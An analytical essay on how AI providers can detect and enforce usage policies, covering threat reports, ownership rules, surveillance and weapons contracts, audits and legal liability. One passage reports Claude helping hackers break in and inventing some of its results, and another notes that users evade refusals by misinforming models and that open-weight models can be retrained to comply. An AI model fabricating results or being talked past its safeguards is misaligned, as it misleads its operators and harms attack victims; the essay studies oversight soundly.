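Public complaints are a poor measure of how often this happens. The start-up developer who wrote on Microsoft's forum that one test run had locked them out for days may well have been innocent, but readers had only the developer's word for it. Some people who complain will have broken the rules, while many innocent users probably rephrase the question or switch to another model without telling anyone. Providers could give a better idea by publishing how many customers appeal and how many appeals succeed.

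### How much do the published cases leave out?

Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren’t typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found, and that it disrupted the activity in every one. This selection is reasonable for readers who defend computer systems, but it leaves out investigations that reached no conclusion and accounts that Anthropic banned by mistake. Readers therefore cannot use the report to estimate how often investigations reach wrong conclusions.

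Totals of banned accounts have a similar weakness. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated systems or its investigators had identified them. If the number doubled the next year, the cause could be more hacking, better detection or stricter enforcement.

A lack of detected misuse is also weak evidence that none occurred. Anthropic found no hacking that used its Fable or Mythos models in the period its September report covers, and points to their extra safeguards. Those safeguards may well be the reason, but Fable 5 dates from June 2026, so the report covers less than three months of its use. Some of the other operations ran for months before Anthropic stopped them.

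Attackers also divide their work among companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a growing number of attackers who appeared to use several AI models. One operation, probably from Russia, had ChatGPT write video prompts that seemed intended for another company's model. OpenAI could see the prompts but not the videos. If each company sees only a harmless-looking part of a plan, they may all miss it unless they share information.

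Even when a company has all the text, it has to infer why someone wrote it. Anthropic calls the Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates an espionage operation. The group's automated tools looked for weaknesses in foreign governments' networks, but Anthropic found that the operators' hands-on break-ins were all against victims in China. They could have been working for the state, building a portfolio to show employers, or both. Anthropic's evidence that they broke into computers is much stronger than its evidence about whom they did it for.

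Inferences about nationality can be weak too. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes accounts that "likely originated in China", and mentions that the users wrote in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs. Those clues alone would also fit a privacy-conscious student in Singapore. OpenAI is right to say "likely", but news reports often drop the word.

Providers have an interest in how these cases look, because a threat report shows customers and regulators that a company is watching for abuse, and a dramatic attack advertises how capable its model is. Anthropic ended its 2025 espionage report by arguing that the abilities used in the attack also make Claude crucial for defending against attacks. But it admitted that Claude had helped hackers break into several organisations and had invented some of its results, which a company writing only for publicity would probably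 have left out.

Outsiders can check parts of these reports. For several of the 2026 cases, Anthropic published network addresses and domain names linked to the attackers, and a company that finds them in its own logs can confirm that the attackers were on its network. The company could not confirm that they used Claude, or that Claude did most of the work, because only Anthropic has the conversations. An outside auditor could check both claims by reading a sample of the conversations under a duty of confidentiality.

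Outside investigations could also give a rough idea of how much a provider misses. If journalists and security firms uncovered 20 operations that had used Claude, without Anthropic's help, and Anthropic had already caught 15 of them, that would suggest that Anthropic catches about three quarters of the operations that outsiders can find. The radio station in Bangui would count as a miss. A provider could publish this comparison without revealing anyone's prompts, but the comparison would not cover misuse that leaves no public trace. The hackers left traces on their victims' computers, and the propagandists needed an audience. If the agency's analysts searched for a journalist's name and never acted on what they found, neither outsiders nor the provider would be likely to notice.

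## Which limits on use can a provider check?

How well a provider can check a rule depends mostly on whether it can see the fact that would show a customer had broken it. Some rules depend on facts the provider already has, such as who pays the bill. But whether an analyst's search for a journalist breaks a rule against mass surveillance depends on why the analyst made it, and if anyone wrote the reason down, it is in the agency's own files.

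### What would prove a breach?

Rules about the customer's identity are the easiest to check. For example, Anthropic does not allow the use of its models in China. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the ban to organisations elsewhere if companies based in China or another unsupported region own more than half of them, either themselves or through other firms. Company registers, ownership filings and payment details can show a breach, and the provider can ask for them before the customer sends its first prompt.

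Ownership can still be hard to trace. Suppose a company in Beijing owns 60% of a firm in Singapore, which owns 60% of a firm in Dublin. The Beijing company indirectly owns 36% of the Dublin firm (60% of 60%), which is below the limit, but it can outvote the other owners at both steps. Anthropic's rule also applies when ownership gives control to a company from an unsupported region, so it would probably bar the Dublin firm. But to discover that control, Anthropic would have to identify the owners of the Dublin firm and then the owners of the Singapore firm.

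Other rules concern what the customer asks for or receives. Anthropic's current usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. The policy forbids users from modifying a biological agent to make it more lethal or easier to transmit. The clause makes no exception for good motives, so a prompt that asks for this, or a response that explains how, is close to proof of a violation.

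The policy's rule on hacking is harder to apply because it bans breaking into systems only "without authorization of the system owner". The same prompt can be allowed or forbidden, depending on whether the owner has given written permission, which the provider has never seen. Anthropic therefore lets security researchers apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program, so part of the check happens before the work starts.

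Some breaches are visible only as a pattern across many requests. For example, the policy forbids customers to "coordinate malicious activity across multiple accounts" to avoid detection. To prove a breach of this rule, an investigator would have to link the accounts, perhaps through a shared payment card or nearly identical prompts, and then compare their activity. That is possible only if someone has kept the requests, and if the group used two providers, neither would have all of them.

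A provider can check a rule about purpose only with evidence of what people intended. The contract described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) bars the Pentagon from letting the system be "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) points out that US agencies have long claimed a legal right to collect Americans' communications incidentally while spying on foreigners. An OpenAI engineer who found thousands of Americans' calls in an archive would therefore still need the orders behind the collection, or a witness, to prove a breach.

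Consent can be just as hard for a provider to see. Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* forbids, for example, using AI agents to track people's online activity "without notification or consent". So whether an employer may use Claude to monitor its staff could depend on a notice in the staff handbook.

A broad ban can be easier to check than one with exceptions. Anthropic's public policy bans tracking people without their consent, including "monitoring in law enforcement investigations", and makes no exception for court orders. If Anthropic knows that a customer is a police force and sees it searching call transcripts for a suspect, it has most of the evidence it needs to establish a violation. Under a special contract that allowed lawful wiretaps but not mass surveillance, Anthropic would also need to see the court orders.

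The last kind of rule limits how customers use the output. OpenAI's contract forbids the Pentagon from using its system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Proof of compliance or violation would have to come from the weapon's logs, the orders given to its operators, or the operators themselves.

An investigator might first have to determine which version of a policy applies. OpenAI says the contract applies the relevant laws and policies as they stood when it was signed. But the wording OpenAI has published gives a date for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons only in a sentence about testing. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to that directive within 90 days.

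Civilian customers face similar rules. Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" Claude's recommendations on matters such as loans, hiring and medical treatment before anyone acts on them. If a bank's log showed an employee approving a refusal every five seconds, that would suggest the reviews weren't meaningful, but the bank, not Anthropic, would have the log. Anthropic also requires customers to tell the people affected that AI was involved, so a rejected borrower, unlike someone on a military target list, knows enough to complain.

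The table shows who could have the evidence in three kinds of deployment. A customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines has all of the evidence.

| Fact that would show a breach | Managed model | Open-weight model on rented chips | Vendor's model on a closed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who the customer is | Provider | Host | Vendor, from the sale |
| What the customer asks for or gets | Provider, during processing | Customer | Customer, or vendor staff if they run the system |
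| A pattern over time | Whoever stores the requests | Customer; the host has only machine records | Customer |
| The purpose | Customer, and sometimes the provider's account team | Customer | Customer, and sometimes cleared vendor staff |
| What happens to the output | Customer, unless the model also carries out the next step | Customer | Customer |

### Why transcription looks the same whatever it is for

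Microsoft lists language translation among the AI services it provides to Israel's defence ministry. A translation model works without information about what the translation is for, so customers have no reason to include it. If a court interpreter and an intelligence unit submitted the same recording to a transcription service, they would get the same transcript, and the records of the two jobs would differ mainly in the account name.

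Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows why a better classifier would not solve this:

odds of surveillance after seeing a request = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often customers engaged in surveillance send such a request, divided by how often other customers do. If both groups send it equally often, the ratio is 1 and the request doesn't change the odds that a customer is engaged in surveillance, however good the classifier is.

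Knowing who a customer is can change the probability of misuse. Suppose one in 1,000 customers who transcribe phone calls does so for mass surveillance, and intelligence agencies are 200 times as common among the customers doing mass surveillance as among the rest. Learning that a customer is an intelligence agency would then raise the probability of mass surveillance from one in 1,000 to about one in six. The provider would have good reason to ask questions, though the agency would still probably be innocent.

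Counting the different voices in the recordings would not by itself distinguish mass surveillance from a phone company's helpline, which would have just as many. To count them, the provider would probably have to make a voiceprint of every caller, and so collect biometric data on the people the rule is meant to protect.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar point in a leaked memo criticising OpenAI's Pentagon deal. He later apologised for the memo, Fortune (2026) reported. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*, he wrote that a model cannot determine whether a person will review its answer, whether the data it analyses comes from Americans, or whether people agreed to share that data. Users can often get past a refusal simply by misinforming the model about the data.

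### Checks before the sale

A provider often can't observe a customer's purpose, but it can ask about it before signing a contract. A review team asks what the customer plans to build, looks at the customer's record and can refuse the sale. Human Rights Watch (2025) argues that companies should do more of these reviews in conflict areas, where the risk of serious abuse is higher, and Microsoft has promised stricter reviews of national security contracts. But a customer can lie or change its plans, and the reviewers work for a company that wants the sale.

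A stated purpose is still useful, because the provider can later compare it with the bill. For example, an agency might say it needs transcription for 200 helpline workers on eight-hour shifts, who can produce at most 1,600 hours of calls a day. If the provider billed the agency for 24,000 hours a day, it would know without listening to any calls that the agency was doing something else.

The provider can also ask the customer to sign a statement that it will not use the service in certain ways. OpenAI says the Pentagon "affirmed" that military intelligence agencies such as the NSA would not use its services without a new agreement. A dishonest customer will sign too, but a false statement gives the provider clear grounds to end the contract and can make a named official responsible. These benefits depend on what the customer signed. OpenAI has published only parts of the contract, so it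 is unclear whether the Pentagon's assurance is binding. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, told The Intercept that a real restriction of this kind would be in the contract.

### Limits that are part of the product

A vendor that sells its model only as a managed service can run its own classifiers and cut off the customer. OpenAI relies on its cloud-only contract to keep its models out of fully autonomous weapons. Cloud-only deployment would rule out a drone that has to keep working after it loses its radio link, but not a system in which a model in the cloud picks the targets and a connected weapon fires without anyone checking.

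Withholding a feature works even if the vendor sees nothing afterwards. Microsoft did this when it disabled some of the Israeli ministry's services, and Google's consultants recommended it for the Israeli military before Project Nimbus began. It suits specialised tools such as facial recognition, but it would do much less to prevent misuse of translation, because a customer who lost access to a translation product could give the same text to a general language model.

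A vendor can also train the model to refuse forbidden requests, and the model keeps this training when it runs in a closed network. OpenAI says it does not supply the Pentagon with models that lack safety training. But trained models do not refuse reliably, even when the problem is evident from the request itself, and anyone who has the files of an open-weight model can retrain it to comply.

Some US officials have tried to stop vendors from building in such limits. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages much of the government's purchasing, proposed a contract clause that would have overridden vendors' safety policies, according to the law firm Baker Botts. Jenner & Block, another law firm, reports that the clause would also have barred AI systems from refusing tasks because of a vendor's discretionary policies, and that the GSA dropped this ban in June. Crowell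 & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the revised draft, which limits the government to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. If the GSA adopts that wording, vendors will be able to compare an agency's use with a written purpose, provided the contract states one more specific than "data analysis".

### Checks after the sale

With a right to audit, a vendor could send someone to inspect a sample of the customer's searches. If 1% of the searches broke the rule, a random sample of 300 would very probably include at least one of them:

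1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

If only one search in 10,000 broke the rule, the chance of finding a violation would fall to about 3%. An audit could uncover routine surveillance but would probably miss one analyst who was stalking a former partner. The auditor would also need the case files to judge each search, and a complete list of searches to sample from. A customer could leave searches off the list or run them on another system. Vendors seldom seem to have the right to carry out such audits. Google once reserved a right to audit how customers ran its air-gapped software, but its current terms for that product omit that right.

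The vendor can have employees with security clearances oversee secret work, as OpenAI plans to do. The Intercept doubts that they could oversee the Pentagon, which has more than two million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian staff. They may also have little authority. CNBC reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would have the final say over how the Pentagon used the technology.

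An outside auditor may be more independent but can miss the same things. Access Now says that the law firm Microsoft hired for its second review of the Israeli military's use of Azure had earlier failed to find any breach of Microsoft's terms. If so, the firm found evidence only after The Guardian published specific allegations.

Whistleblowers can reveal the purpose of a project, which logs rarely show. Microsoft lets any employee report concerns anonymously and promises not to retaliate. But anonymity gives little protection if only four cleared engineers know about the project, and secrecy laws may forbid them to describe it. The people who know the most usually work for the customer. A former Pentagon official asked whether a general who objected to the military's misuse of OpenAI's systems could report it without Hegseth moving them to another post. Vendors could open their reporting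 channels to customers' staff, but those staff would have to trust a foreign or commercial organisation with their names or secrets.

Hardware could produce a report that doesn't depend on anyone being brave enough to speak up. A classifier running inside a protected region could count the searches it flagged, and the hardware could sign the total. On a closed network, an official could carry the report out on a drive each month. Researchers have proposed similar signed records for safety tests and for the guardrails of AI agents.

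Such a report would show that the program ran, but not that people had entered true information. The software could also require a warrant with a court's digital signature before searching for a person. The signature would show that a judge had approved the search, which no classifier can determine from a transcript. Courts would have to issue digitally signed warrants, and the customer could still run unauthorised searches on another model.

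### Should providers look harder?

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, accuses Google and Amazon of choosing not to know what Israel does with their services under Project Nimbus. Google's staff warned of the risks before the company signed, and Microsoft's experience showed that such risks were real. EFF acknowledges that conclusive public evidence of misuse has not emerged for every company, but calls waiting for it "willful blindness". According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 59 shareholders made a similar argument when they co-filed the 2025 proposal asking Microsoft for better checks. They said that a lack of visibility is not an acceptable way to manage risk.

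EFF wants both companies to publish an independent assessment of Nimbus and explain how they enforce their AI principles in government contracts. It also wants them to suspend services when there is a credible risk of serious harm, even without proof. The companies could do all of this without reading their customers' files. But suspending services without proof would cut off some innocent customers, and a hospital or an emergency service can be badly harmed if it loses its cloud host because of a false accusation.

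The privacy objection applies to a different kind of checking, in which a provider searches customers' content for misuse. This is itself surveillance, mostly of people whom nobody suspects of anything. The agency's callers would have two organisations going through their conversations instead of one. A government could also benefit from searches that it would need a warrant to make itself. *Supreme Court Decimates Key Remedies for Tech Complicity in Human Rights Abuse* (Batt, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Chatrie v. United States* that police carry out a search under the Constitution when they obtain phone location data from technology companies. They will therefore generally need a warrant. But this constitutional limit binds the government, not a company that decides to search its own records.

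People who worry about dangerous AI want more monitoring, especially of the most capable models. Secret use of a weak model can do limited harm, but a model that can run a hacking campaign may do a great deal before anyone outside notices. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic called 30-day storage "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests", Axios reported. The claim is more credible because the rule was likely to drive customers away. However, Anthropic's later plan to let businesses hold the logs suggests that the provider does not have to store them itself.

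Governments object to vendors judging what the state may lawfully do. In a January 2026 memo quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*, Hegseth demanded models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The June 2026 White House memorandum tells national security agencies to ensure no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, with exceptions of up to a year. The memorandum also forbids unlawful surveillance and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for preventing it.

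Elected officials have a better claim than a vendor to make military decisions, but that doesn't make "lawful use" an adequate limit. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* cites a New York Times report that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to allow the analysis of commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. According to The Intercept, the Defense Intelligence Agency had already bought Americans' location data without a warrant, with its lawyers' approval. A rule that allows every lawful use would therefore permit the kind of analysis that most worried Anthropic. The June memorandum is aimed at a company's power to interfere with an agency's use of its model. It does not expressly forbid a vendor to observe that use if the vendor cannot block it.

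The case for reading more content is strongest for rules about weapons and malicious code, because the prompt itself is evidence and an automated check can find it. The case is weakest for rules about surveillance, because a provider could read millions of private conversations that an agency had recorded and still not know why it recorded them. The provider would learn more by finding out who owns the account, asking for the court order, comparing the bill with the stated purpose, and following up credible reports.

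### Does knowing make a provider liable?

A provider's lawyers may see another risk in checking how customers use its services, because what a company knows can affect whether a court holds it responsible for a customer's crimes. This risk was greater in the United States before 2026. EFF's *Google and Amazon* argued that the two companies would find it harder to claim ignorance as reports of abuses against Palestinians continued.

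The US Supreme Court removed much of that risk on 23 June 2026 in *Cisco Systems v. Doe*. Members of the Falun Gong spiritual movement had sued Cisco, an American maker of network equipment, and two of its executives. They alleged that Cisco had built surveillance systems that helped the Chinese government identify, arrest and torture them, and had promoted the systems as useful for the crackdown on Falun Gong. According to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action* (2026), the 6–3 decision held that courts cannot create new grounds for lawsuits under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that foreign victims of abuses had used to sue in American courts. It also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act does not cover people who aid and abet torture.

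Batt explains that an executive who knowingly supplies technology that helps a government torture people is now not liable under the torture law, which never applied to companies. So under these two statutes, proof that a provider knew about the abuse would usually make no difference. In a critical commentary published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an expert who had joined a brief supporting the victims noted that the court could have sent the case back for judges to examine the evidence of Cisco's role.

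According to Batt, victims can still sue in other countries, although those courts may lack jurisdiction over an American company and the evidence may be hard to get from abroad. They can also bring claims in American courts under a state's ordinary injury law or under foreign law. In 2024, a Florida jury found the banana company Chiquita responsible under Colombian law for financing a paramilitary group that had killed the plaintiffs' relatives.

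Campaigners are making it harder for companies to claim they did not know about alleged misuse. In Abolitionist Law Center's *Google LLC Provided With Notice Of Legal Exposure* (2026), a letter from May, lawyers told Google's executives that the company's work for Israel could expose them to civil and criminal liability in several countries. Access Now says that UN officials, civil society groups and Microsoft's own workers have given Microsoft similar warnings. Such a letter can help prove that executives knew of an accusation, but not that the accusation was true or that they knew which service the customer had misused. The *Cisco* decision weakened the threat of American lawsuits but did not change the law in other countries.

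Refusing to look isn't always a defence either. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a defendant as wilfully blind if it believed a fact was highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. EFF uses "wilful blindness" more loosely. Under the court's test, a host that never opens customers' files because of a privacy policy it applies to everyone would probably not be wilfully blind, but a manager who cancelled an investigation after receiving an engineer's detailed report might be.

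The EU's rules for hosts and the American export rule on advanced chips also make a company's duties depend on what it knows. A cautious lawyer could therefore advise a provider to investigate only when it has to. Legislators could weaken this incentive to avoid investigating by protecting providers that investigate in good faith, as the EU already does for hosts, and by penalising those that ignore a credible and specific report.
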